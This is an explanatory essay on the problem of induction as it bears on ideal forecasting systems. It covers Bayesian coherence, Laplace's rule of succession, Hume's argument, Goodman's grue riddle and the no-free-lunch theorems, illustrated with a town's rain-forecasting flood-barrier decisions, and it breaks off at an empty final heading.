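# Can a perfectly rational decision system reliably predict the future from past experience?

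## What "perfectly rational" and "reliable" mean

Inductive inference is reasoning from cases people have observed to cases they have not, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. Nearly all forecasting depends on it. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument that past experience cannot justify predictions about the future, along with the main replies. Researchers in probability theory, statistics and computer science later studied the same problem using an idealised reasoner, which makes no errors in logic or arithmetic but knows about the world only from what has already happened.

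A decision system is anything that turns a record of past experience into choices, such as a person, a committee or a piece of software. Dawid's paper on probability forecasting, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), mentions a medical diagnosis program whose makers tune it on one set of patients and then apply it to new ones. Whether anyone could rely on a perfectly rational decision system depends a good deal on what "rational" and "rely" mean.

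### Coherence and choice

The standard ideal combines a rule for holding beliefs, a rule for changing them and a rule for acting on them.

Beliefs come in degrees, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and these degrees must obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these laws for a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. No possibility gets a negative number, the numbers add up to 1, and the degree of belief in any proposition is the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which it is true. It follows that nobody should believe a proposition more strongly than something it entails, a norm that the Encyclopedia's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls No Drop. Someone who gives rain on both Saturday and Sunday a higher probability than rain on Saturday has made a mistake, whatever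 the weather turns out to be.

The best-known argument for these laws is about betting. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain and to degree 0.30 that it will not. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains then looks fair at $75, and a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry looks fair at $30. Buying both costs $105, but exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses $5 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument has known weaknesses. Someone who hates gambling may turn down fair bets while holding sensible beliefs, and the risk of losing money is an odd reason for a rule about belief. Some philosophers therefore prefer to argue from accuracy, pointing out that for any beliefs that break the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth in every possible case. Both arguments consider every possibility, and neither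 uses any information about which one is actual, so it would be surprising if anyone could learn tomorrow's weather from the laws they support.

When evidence arrives, the beliefs have to change in a particular way. Write P(H) for the belief in a hypothesis H beforehand and P(H | E) for the belief in H given evidence E. Bayes's rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so H gains when the evidence was more probable under H than it was overall, and loses when it was less probable. In the simplest case the evidence rules some possibilities out. Their probabilities go to zero and the remaining ones all grow by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, which leaves the ratios among the survivors as they were. If one surviving possibility was twice as probable as another beforehand, it still is, and no amount of evidence that both predicted equally well will ever change that. Beliefs that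 obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes's rule are *coherent*, and coherence in this sense is the standard formal meaning of rational belief.

To choose an act, a system with coherent beliefs also needs utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it prefers each outcome to the others. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. The rational system chooses the act with the highest expected utility or, if it counts losses, the lowest expected loss. Sometimes that means preparing for the less likely outcome. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, where missing a cancer is a loss of 1 and needless treatment or testing is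 a loss of 0.01. Treating the patient has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the doctor should treat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. A decision with small stakes in a single currency and one precise probability avoids all four.

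### A rain forecaster

Take a small program that forecasts rain for one town, one day at a time, and has nothing to go on but the count of wet and dry days so far. Its *model*, the explicitly stated set of hypotheses over which it spreads its belief, contains one hypothesis for every number θ between 0 and 1: each day has chance θ of rain, whatever happened on the other days. Before any data it spreads belief evenly over these values. If θ is the true chance, a particular sequence with r rainy days among n has probability θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and averaging this over all values of θ gives r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. To get the forecast, work out the same quantity for the sequence with one more rainy day on the end, and divide. Nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

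(r + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. With no data it gives 1/2. After 90 rainy days in 100 it gives 91/102, or about 0.89.

Suppose the town decides each evening whether to put up a flood barrier. The barrier costs 1, and a rainy day without it costs 5. If p is the probability of rain, leaving the barrier down has an expected loss of 5p, so putting it up has the lower expected loss whenever p exceeds 0.2. At p = 0.89, the expected loss without the barrier is about 4.5, so the town puts the barrier up.

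Laplace's own example of the rule of succession drew criticism. In a passage quoted in Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), he took 5,000 years of history, or 1,826,213 days with a sunrise on each, and put the odds that the sun will rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that anyone who knew the mechanism of the sunrise should be far more confident, but many of his critics ignored this. One of them observed that by the same reasoning a ten-year-old has an 11/12 chance of living another year, and a man of eighty an 81/82 chance. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the rule does not apply to lifespans, because people know more about ageing than a count of birthdays and because the years of a life are not independent. This reply seems right, but it draws on knowledge from outside the formula, and a user who lacked that knowledge could not tell from the arithmetic that the rule did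 not apply.

The rule also gives a much higher probability to success on the next day than to a long run of successes. Zabell shows that after n successes in n trials, the probability that all N trials will be successes is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If it has rained in a town on each of the first 100 days, the rule gives a probability of 101/102 for rain tomorrow, but only 101/1,001, about one in ten, for unbroken rain through day 1,000.

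### What coherence leaves open

Bayes's rule turns old beliefs into new ones, so a system needs some beliefs to start with. These starting probabilities are its *prior*, and the rules above constrain them very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which beliefs are reasonable in a given situation.

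A second town buys a different program, the desert program. It uses the same model, but its prior is the set of beliefs the rain forecaster would have reached after 998 dry days. After 90 rainy days in 100, it forecasts rain with a probability of 91/1,100, about 0.08, so the barrier stays down. Both programs are coherent and have processed the same hundred days without error.

More data would bring these two closer together. After 9,000 rainy days in 10,000, the forecasts would be 0.90 and 0.82. But more data cannot correct some other priors. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person is coherent, but they give a dry odd-numbered day a probability of zero. If one occurred, Bayes's rule would be undefined, because it divides by the probability of the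 evidence. Coherence also doesn't require a pattern in the data to raise the expectation that the pattern will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology points out that after a hundred black ravens, confidence that the next raven will be black may rise, stay the same or fall, depending on the prior.

Bayesians disagree about whether rationality constrains the prior beyond coherence. Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be unbiased, which they take to mean, roughly, that it spreads belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Laplace's even spread over θ fits that idea, though it assumes a model that someone had already chosen.

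The choice of model brings in an *inductive assumption*, which is what a learner takes for granted about how seen cases relate to unseen ones (called inductive bias in machine learning). Both programs assume that days are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., which means that every day's weather, past or future, is drawn separately from the same distribution, like tosses of one bent coin. A weaker assumption is that the weather is *stationary*, which means that its probability laws do not depend on the date, though days may influence one another. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.95 and a dry day with probability 0.45, and that the first day is rainy with probability 0.9. Before any weather is observed, every later day also has a 0.9 chance of rain, and the process is stationary. It is not i.i.d., because the chance of rain depends on the previous day's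 weather. A program that only counts days will still forecast about 0.9 after a dry day, when the true chance is 0.45.

### What a user might want from the forecasts

"Reliable" has at least three exact meanings, and a system can have one of these properties while lacking another.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, of the events to which it gives probability p, a proportion close to p occur. Of the days with a 30% forecast of rain, for example, about 30% should be wet. Over many evenings with the same forecast p, the town's average loss from leaving the barrier down is then about 5p. Dawid notes that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. If it rains on odd-numbered days and never on even ones, Laplace's rule settles near 1/2 and is perfectly calibrated in the long run, because half the days are wet. But the town puts up the barrier every evening,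 at twice the cost it would bear if someone noticed the pattern. Kadane's eccentric would forecast better here. Dawid's stricter test checks calibration on subsets of days that the tester picks without seeing their outcomes, such as all the days that follow a rainy one. The program fails this test, because on those days it forecasts about 1/2 and it never rains.

*Convergence to the truth* means that, as data accumulate, the reasoner's probability for a hypothesis tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Such a system would eventually forecast as well as someone who knew the process behind the weather. But the definition sets no deadline, and the town has to decide tonight. The prior can also prevent convergence to a true hypothesis. Under an even spread over θ, each exact value of θ has probability zero, so the hypothesis that the chance of rain is exactly 1 stays at zero even after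 a million rainy days. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point with black ravens. The probability that θ is very close to 1 does approach 1. So does the probability that θ is exactly 1 if the prior gives that hypothesis a probability of one half, in which case n rainy days out of n raise it to (n + 1)/(n + 2). But this solves the problem only for the one value singled out in advance.

*Regret* is a predictor's total loss minus that of a stated comparator on the same sequence of events. Suppose the first 10 days are dry and the next 90 wet. A town that follows Laplace's rule puts its barrier up for the first three days, then leaves it down because the forecast no longer exceeds 0.2. It is flooded on days 11 and 12 and puts the barrier up again from day 13. Its total cost is 3 + 10 + 88 = 101. Putting the barrier up every evening would have cost 100, so regret against that policy is 1. Regret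 is 11 against a clairvoyant who uses the barrier only on wet days, at a total cost of 90. Low regret means that switching to the comparator would have saved little, but the predictor and comparator can both do badly. In the town with alternating rain, the program has almost no regret against a barrier every evening, and both cost twice what they need to.

### Where errors come from

A forecast can go wrong because of faulty reasoning, as with the bettor who assigns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.30, or because there is too little data. If the true chance of rain is 0.9, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the first two days will both be dry. The program would then forecast a 1/4 chance of rain, and only more days of data would correct it.

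Prediction can also go wrong because the future differs from the past, or at least doesn't relate to it in the way the learner assumed. A changing environment is the clearest example. If the chance of rain drops from 0.9 to 0.1 on day 101, the forecast will typically stay above 0.2 for about 700 days, even though each forecast applies Bayes's rule to the model correctly. During that time, the town will keep paying for a barrier that is no longer worth its price.

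Perfect rationality removes faulty reasoning but not the other two problems. The precise question is therefore which guarantees of calibration, convergence or low regret on future events follow from rationality and past data alone, and which also need an inductive assumption.

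## Hume's argument that the past cannot vouch for the future

Hume argued that reason and past data alone support no expectation about unobserved cases, even for an excellent reasoner. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, quotes Hume on "a man of ever so strong natural reason and abilities" who cannot work out what an entirely new object will do, however closely he examines it. Adam, for example, could not have told from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. People learn such things from experience, and Hume asked what entitles them to infer from the bread they have eaten that the next loaf will also nourish them.

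### The argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in eight premises, which come down to these steps:

1. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases presupposes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones.
2. Any argument for this presupposition must proceed either by reasoning alone or from experience.
3. Reasoning alone can prove only what it would be contradictory to deny, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
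4. Any argument from experience already takes the resemblance for granted, and an argument may not take for granted what it sets out to show.
5. So there is no argument for the presupposition, and no inference that depends on it is justified.

Philosophers call the presupposition that the future will resemble the past the *uniformity principle*. Logic and definitions cannot prove it, because a morning without a sunrise, unlike a four-sided triangle, is not a contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either. People have always expected the future to resemble the past and have mostly been right, but that record covers only what they have already observed. To extend it to the future, they would have to assume that what they have not observed resembles what they have, which is the uniformity principle itself.

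Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a natural instinct that he thought might be less liable to error than slow deliberate reasoning. He did not conclude that the inferences fail or that people should stop making them. Scholars therefore disagree about what he meant to establish. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim, that reasoning does not produce these expectations, and as never drawing the conclusion about justification. Others think he was attacking only the rationalists of his day, who believed that some inductive arguments were demonstrative, but this makes it hard to explain why half his argument deals with appeals to experience.

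The problem of justification remains whatever Hume intended. Norton finds that nineteenth-century logicians mostly ignored it and that Bertrand Russell revived it in 1912. Russell separated the question of whether an expectation is justified from the psychological question of what causes it. His example was a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. The daily feeding explains why the chicken expects more food, but gives no assurance that it will get any. Similarly, someone can read a program's code and see why it forecasts rain without knowing whether to trust the forecast.

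### Most samples resemble their population

Logic may be able to prove that the next loaf of bread will probably nourish us, even if it cannot prove that it will. Laplace's rule of succession seems to do this, but only if we assume a model and a prior. Donald Williams in 1947 and David Stove in 1986 tried to reach the same result by counting.

Williams started from the fact that most large samples closely match the population they come from. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the share of samples that don't. If every member of a population either has some property or lacks it, then in at most a fraction 2exp(−2nε²) of the possible samples of size n, the proportion with that property differs from the population's by ε or more. For samples of 1,000 and a difference of 5 percentage points, that is 2exp(−5), or about 1.3%. The bound does not depend on the size of the population.

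Williams combined this fact with a principle that looks like pure logic. If 90% of the rabbits in a population are white, and all you know about an animal is that it belongs to that population, you should be 90% confident that it is white. Likewise, if nearly 99% of samples match their population, and what people have observed is a sample, they should be nearly 99% confident that it matches. If it rained on 90% of a town's first 1,000 days, people there could then conclude that it rains on between 85% and 95% of all the town's days, past and future.

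The past is not a random sample of the past and future together. Suppose the population is 10,000 consecutive days, and the town's residents have seen the first 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality applies to all possible sets of 1,000 days, nearly all of which are scattered across the whole period, but the residents could only have observed the earliest set. If it rains on all of the first 1,000 days and on none of the other 9,000, the sample shows 100% rain and the true figure is 10%. The inequality still holds, because it allows for a small share of unrepresentative samples, and this is one of them.

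Defenders of the argument reply that nobody needs to know that a sample is random, as long as they have no reason to think it is biased. That seems fair for a sample of rabbits. But when the sample is made up of days, everyone knows that it includes only the earlier ones. Whether this biases the sample depends on whether later days are like earlier ones, so the argument still depends on the uniformity principle.

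Even when the draws really are random, a procedure that is usually right can still give a conclusion that is not credible on a particular occasion. Ian Hacking drew this distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose that 9,999 urns out of 10,000 contain half white balls, and one contains 55% white. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 1,000 balls from it, putting each back before drawing the next. Before the draw, the chance that the sample will miss the urn's true share of white balls by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If 550 of the balls turn out to be white, that result is about 150 times as probable with the 55% urn as with a half-white one. But half-white urns are 9,999 times as common, so Bayes's rule gives a probability of about 98.5% that the urn is half white and the sample has missed by 5 points. Knowing how far to trust the sample therefore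 requires a prior, which here is how common each kind of urn is.

Many people suspect that the argument gets its prior from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, argues that this principle, if anything, supports the sceptic. A simple case shows how it could. If the town spreads its belief evenly over the possible values of the chance of rain, it gets Laplace's rule. If it instead gives equal probability to every complete sequence of wet and dry days, its forecast for tomorrow is still 1/2 after a hundred wet days, because the sequence that continues with rain and the one that continues without it started with equal probability and both fit the data.

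Williams's reasoning is still useful where people have independent grounds for treating past and future as one population. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, applies it to calibration. He calls predictions for a set of events calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The average calibration error is the difference between these two totals, divided by the number of events in the set. Höltgen shows that among all samples of d predictions from a larger population, the fraction whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is less than exp(−dε²/2). The same bound applies to samples whose average error is lower than the population's by ε or more. So if a forecaster overstates the chance of rain by 20 points on average, at most 0.4% of samples of 500 forecasts would misleadingly show an average error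 below 5 points.

Höltgen says he is not offering an a priori justification of induction, and that the result applies only where there is reason to believe the sample is unbiased. If the chance of rain falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after day 500, a forecaster who says 0.9 every day will have an excellent record through day 500 and will overstate the chance by 80 percentage points every day after that.

### Defending induction by induction

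Other philosophers accept that the case for induction has to come from experience, but deny that this circularity is a problem. For example, most inferences by the rule "when most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs" have succeeded, so, by the same rule, most inferences by it succeed. Philosophers call this argument *rule-circular* because it uses the rule it supports, whereas an ordinary circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises.

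James Van Cleve defended inductive arguments for induction on externalist grounds. An externalist holds that someone who follows a reliable rule ends up with justified beliefs, whether or not they can show that the rule is reliable. Deduction seems to be in much the same position. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p and that p implies q, but will not accept q. Achilles keeps adding premises that spell out the rule, and the tortoise accepts each one but still refuses to draw the conclusion. If nobody can justify deduction to a reasoner who won't use it, it may be unreasonable to demand such a justification for induction.

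The standard objection is that bad rules can pass the same test. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a counter-inductive rule, which tells its user to expect the opposite of whatever has mostly happened. If a program that follows this rule has been wrong nine days out of ten, then by that rule its failures are an excellent reason to expect it to succeed. Induction has a better record, but pointing this out does not settle the dispute, because the inductivist and the counter-inductivist disagree about whether a good record counts in a rule's favour.

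David Papineau, who also defends rule-circular arguments, concedes that this one is "not supposed to do very much". It cannot persuade a sceptic, but it lets people who already rely on induction check that their beliefs are consistent with one another. Norton doubts that human reasoning would pass even this check, since people see patterns where there are none and credit dubious remedies with chance recoveries. The externalist is right that a system can be reliable without anyone being able to prove it. But a town choosing between two programs needs a reason to think one of them is reliable, and externalism does not supply one.

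### Particular facts in place of a general principle

Defenders of rule-circular arguments still look for one rule behind all inductions, but it isn't obvious that there is one, or that all inductions share a single presupposition. The uniformity principle is vague, because the future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. For example, someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect this to continue. Nelson Goodman developed a similar complaint into a riddle about which regularities to project. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha accuse Hume of a plain fallacy. Every induction presupposes something, but it doesn't follow that all inductions presuppose the same thing, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother.

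John Norton takes this idea furthest in *The Material Theory of Induction*, where he argues that there are no universal rules of induction, and that background facts about the subject make an inductive inference good or bad. We can conclude from a few samples that all bismuth melts at 271°C, because samples of the same element generally have the same physical properties. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has forms with different melting points. No comparable fact supports the inference about birthdays. Rathmanner and Hutter reasoned the same way when they said that Laplace's rule does not apply to lifespans.

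The background facts need support from further facts, which need support in turn, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. Norton thinks the regress is harmless and illustrates it with the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the physicist Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam, chemical reactions and electric currents. In each case he found that when one capacity for work disappeared, another took its place. Each case rested on other people's experiments, such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Tracing the evidence further leads to more ordinary physics. In Norton's view, this whole network justifies induction, and looking for one principle behind it is like the old search for a vital spirit that animates living things.

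John Worrall and Thomas Kelly objected that the network could never have got started. If people at first knew only particular facts, they had no general fact to support their first generalisation. Norton replies that scientists can adopt the missing fact as a hypothesis and look for evidence for it later. If they find none, they have to give up whatever they inferred using it.

This is a good description of how scientists work, and it helps someone using a forecast to ask which facts must hold for the forecast to be any good. It's less clear that it answers Hume. Sober agrees that each induction has its own presuppositions but still thinks the sceptic wins, because present observations alone are never enough to support a belief about anything else. Okasha is more hopeful, and suggests that infinite regresses may be less bad than vicious circles. Sober seems to be right, at least about the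 future. Every experiment in the network has already happened, so the hypothesis that energy is always conserved and the hypothesis that it is conserved only until midnight tonight fit the results equally well. A scientist would dismiss the midnight hypothesis by relying on other generalisations about nature, but someone could invent midnight versions of those too. Norton himself writes that any particular inductive inference will reliably fail in a world unsuited to it, and that whether our world is suited to it is a contingent matter of fact.

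### Popper's attempt to do without induction

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument but thought that science could proceed anyway, because scientists do not extrapolate from data. In his account, they make bold guesses, deduce predictions from them, and reject a guess when a prediction fails. Hume's argument does not apply to this last step, which requires only deduction, since a hypothesis that entails a false prediction must be false.

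Salmon objected that deduction from past observations cannot settle practical choices that depend on the future. Suppose it has rained on each of the first hundred days, and a town must decide tonight whether to put up its flood barrier. One hypothesis is that it rains every day. Another is that it rains every day up to day 100 and never again. The town should put up the barrier if the first hypothesis is true, but would waste money doing so if the second is true. The observations have refuted neither, so on a strictly deductive view the town has no reason to prefer one over the other.

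Popper allowed that some unrefuted hypotheses are better "corroborated" than others, meaning roughly that they have survived more severe tests. If corroboration only records how a hypothesis has done so far, it gives the town no basis for predicting tomorrow. Using it as a guide to tomorrow would mean relying on past performance to predict future performance, which is induction. Popper's account may still be a fair description of how scientists eliminate theories, but a decision system also has to predict what will happen.

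### How much a sceptic can doubt

Skyrms (2014), in *Grades of Inductive Skepticism*, calls trying to answer a thoroughgoing sceptic "a fool's game" and instead considers sceptics who don't doubt everything. These sceptics all have coherent beliefs but differ in what else they accept.

The mildest sceptic accepts that each day has some fixed chance of rain and doubts only that anyone can learn this chance from the record. Thomas Bayes and Laplace answered this sceptic by starting with an even spread of belief over the possible chances. Skyrms points out that the spread need not be even, as long as the sceptic gives some positive probability to every interval of possible chances, however short. Someone who claims not to know the chance ought to do this anyway. Given enough data, any such spread of belief leads to forecasts close to the observed frequency, and the sceptic's beliefs converge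 to the true chance with probability 1. A dogmatist who is sure that the chance is above 1/2 will never discover that it is really 1/4, but such a person is not a sceptic and is certain of finding the true value.

A bolder sceptic denies, as Hume did, that there are any chances in the world. Suppose this sceptic still thinks the order of the days is irrelevant, so that sequences of the same length with the same number of wet days, such as wet-wet-dry, wet-dry-wet and dry-wet-wet, are equally probable. Such beliefs are *exchangeable*. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless sequence of days will forecast exactly as if each day had the same unknown chance of rain and they had a prior over that chance. This sceptic must also believe, with probability 1, that the proportion of wet days will approach a limit and that their own forecasts will converge to it.

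Even people who make the weaker assumption that order matters but the date does not, and so treat the weather as stationary, must be certain that the proportion of wet days will settle down. Skyrms also considers a sceptic who will not commit to Bayes's rule. If this sceptic regards a series of future changes in their beliefs as genuine learning, coherence requires their probability today to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. They must then be certain that their beliefs will eventually settle down.

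These results are a problem for a sceptic who doubts induction but makes everyday judgements of probability, since those judgements often already contain a commitment to learn from experience. Someone with exchangeable beliefs learns from the record only if they are also uncertain about the chance. A person who spreads belief evenly over complete sequences has exchangeable beliefs but forecasts 1/2 for ever, because that prior amounts to certainty that the chance is 1/2.

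A sceptic can also refuse to assume exchangeability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future, so a sceptic who accepts it has already granted what Hume said nobody could prove. Skyrms notes that nobody has to believe there will be a future at all, and concludes that absolute scepticism is unanswerable.

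Suppose two ideal reasoners watch the same hundred wet days. One follows Laplace's rule and expects rain on day 101. The other has the same beliefs about the first hundred days, but has been certain from the start that the weather on day 101 will be the opposite of whatever has been most common until then, and so forecasts a dry day. Both are coherent, and more memory or computing power would change neither forecast. The first reasoner may still be right, but Hume's argument shows that logic alone cannot settle the point on which they differ, which is whether day 101 will be like the days before it.

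## Which regularity will continue: Goodman's riddle and the no-free-lunch theorems

Even if the sceptic grants that the future will resemble the past, the town still has no forecast, because the future could resemble the past in many respects, and some of them lead to opposite predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman first made this point in 1946, and nine years later he published its best-known version, which uses an invented colour word, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved theorems that extend the point to every possible learning program.

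### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented the word *grue* for objects that are either green and observed before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If these emeralds support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, they seem to give just as much support to the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any emerald not observed before 2030 is blue. The two hypotheses disagree only about those emeralds, and neither requires any emerald to change colour.

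*Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that grue disproves the rule that a generalisation is confirmed by its instances. The rain forecaster has the same problem. Call a day "wry" if it is one of the first 100 and wet, or if it comes later and is dry. If the first 100 days are all wet, they are also all wry. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 101/102 that day 101 will be wet if the forecaster counts wet days, but the same probability that it will be wry, and therefore dry, if the forecaster counts wry days. The town would put up its flood barrier on the first forecast and leave it down on the second, although the formula and the weather are the same.

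Most people's first objection is that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are observed before 2030 and are blue, or are not observed before then and are green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The same reply applies to anyone who prefers the green hypothesis for its simplicity, because it is simpler only in a language that already has the word "green".

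People can see that a stone is green, but not that it is grue, without looking at a calendar. This makes "green" an easier word to apply, but it is no evidence about the colour of stones still underground.

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. They have made many predictions about green things and none about grue things, so "green" is *entrenched* and "grue" is not. Goodman thought that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, people should prefer the one with the better-entrenched words. He thought "green" was the right category because it had become entrenched, not the other way around.

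Entrenchment is a fair description of how people choose, but it gives little assurance that they choose well. Every successful prediction about green emeralds would also have succeeded in terms of grue, so the success of those predictions cannot favour "green". By Goodman's test, a community that had always made its predictions in terms of grue would be entitled to continue. Entrenchment helps even less with a program that builds its own categories from raw measurements, because most of those categories have no name in any language and no history of use. Its makers could restrict it to categories that people already use, but the program would then inherit those people's inductive assumption.

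### Three bowls of oatmeal

Goodman invented one rival to the hypothesis that people normally accept, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems cover all the rivals at once. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the theorems with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A forecasting algorithm needs a prediction for every record it could face: the empty record on day 1, T or N on day 2, and TT, TN, NT or NN on day 3. Two possible predictions for each of these seven records give 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

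The table shows how many mistakes two of them make. Both predict a tasty bowl on day 1. After that, one always predicts that the bowl will be like yesterday's, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| History | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
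| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both algorithms have an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The other 126 algorithms have the same profile. An algorithm always makes the same prediction on day 1, so if we know whether that prediction was right, we know how the first bowl tasted. This tells us what the algorithm predicts on day 2, and the same reasoning gives us the second and third bowls. Each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong predictions therefore belongs to exactly one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2, the same as guessing.

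David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the original theorems for classification, in which a learner studies labelled examples and then labels new cases. Suppose that bowls of oatmeal differ only in temperature, colour and smell, each with two possibilities, and that these features determine which of two tastes a bowl has. There are then eight kinds of bowl. If someone has tried six of them, there are four possible combinations of tastes for the other two. Whatever the person predicts, both predictions are right in one combination, exactly one is right in two, and neither is right in the fourth.

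Wolpert's theorem covers any finite number of kinds of bowl, and allows taste to vary by chance within each kind. It averages uniformly over all possible worlds, so the probability that a bowl of a given kind is tasty is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other kinds. Averaged this way, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the kinds outside its sample, for every sample size smaller than the number of kinds.

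Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that these theorems formalise Goodman's argument, and that researchers are wrong to call them a version of Hume's. The proof pairs every concept that a learner extends correctly to new cases with another that agrees with it on all the training data and disagrees with it everywhere else, just as grue agrees with green on every emerald seen so far. On this reading, the trouble is that the data support every conclusion, rather than none.

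Lauc's reading suits the classification theorem, which assumes that the same relation between features and labels holds for old and new cases. Even with this kind of uniformity, learners do no better than chance on average. The reading suits the oatmeal forecasts less well, since nothing there connects one day to the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the theorems to the half of Hume's argument that concerns reasoning alone, because the theorems show that we can suppose without contradiction that a given algorithm will do badly. The two readings are compatible, because a grue-like construction is one way to prove what Hume said about logic.

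### Are all learning algorithms equally good?

Wolpert wrote that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". One of his examples was cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods. It holds back part of the data and picks the method that makes the fewest mistakes on that part. According to Wolpert, it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that makes the most mistakes.

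He said in the original paper that he did not mean the two work equally well in practice. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), where he criticises a later defence of induction, he writes that the theorems apply only to certain aspects of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Popular summaries are often less careful. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that at least two different theorems share the name, and that people cite Wolpert's for claims it does not contain.

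Wolpert's claim was about what anyone can prove without assumptions, but the uniform average is itself an assumption. It treats the label of every unseen case as a fair coin toss, however many cases the learner has seen. The forecaster in the previous section who gave equal probability to every complete sequence of wet and dry days made the same assumption, and so still put the chance of rain at 1/2 after a hundred wet days. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that the uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible. We should not expect some learners to do better than others there.

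Wolpert defended the uniform average by arguing that anyone who rejects it has to choose some other weighting of the possible worlds, and that for every weighting that favours one algorithm there is another that favours its rival. He concluded that the uniform weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is now averaging uniformly over weightings and needs a reason for that too. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of an objective probability that the universe contains one learning problem and not another. They think Wolpert has to justify his own weighting, whereas he thought users had to show that the true weighting suits their algorithm. I find no gap in their objection, but it doesn't help the town much, because defeating Wolpert's argument that all forecasters are equal does not show that any particular forecaster is good.

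The result also depends on counting all mistakes equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it may not hold for other measures of loss. In the flood barrier example, if rain had a probability of 1/2 every day regardless of past weather, the average loss would be 2.5 with the barrier down and 1 with it up. Putting it up every evening would then beat any policy that sometimes left it down. So some policies are better than others even in a world where learning is impossible, although the best policy there ignores the weather record.

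A weaker theorem holds without the uniform average. For every learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the oatmeal example, if each bowl turns out to be the opposite of what the first algorithm predicts, a second algorithm that always makes the opposite prediction is right every day. *No free lunch theorems* adds that, for any finite sample, even an algorithm that would eventually find the best possible rule does poorly on some distribution of the data. So no learner that uses data alone succeeds everywhere that some other learner would. Each has an inductive assumption, and where it does well depends on that assumption.

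### Do most possible worlds favour induction?

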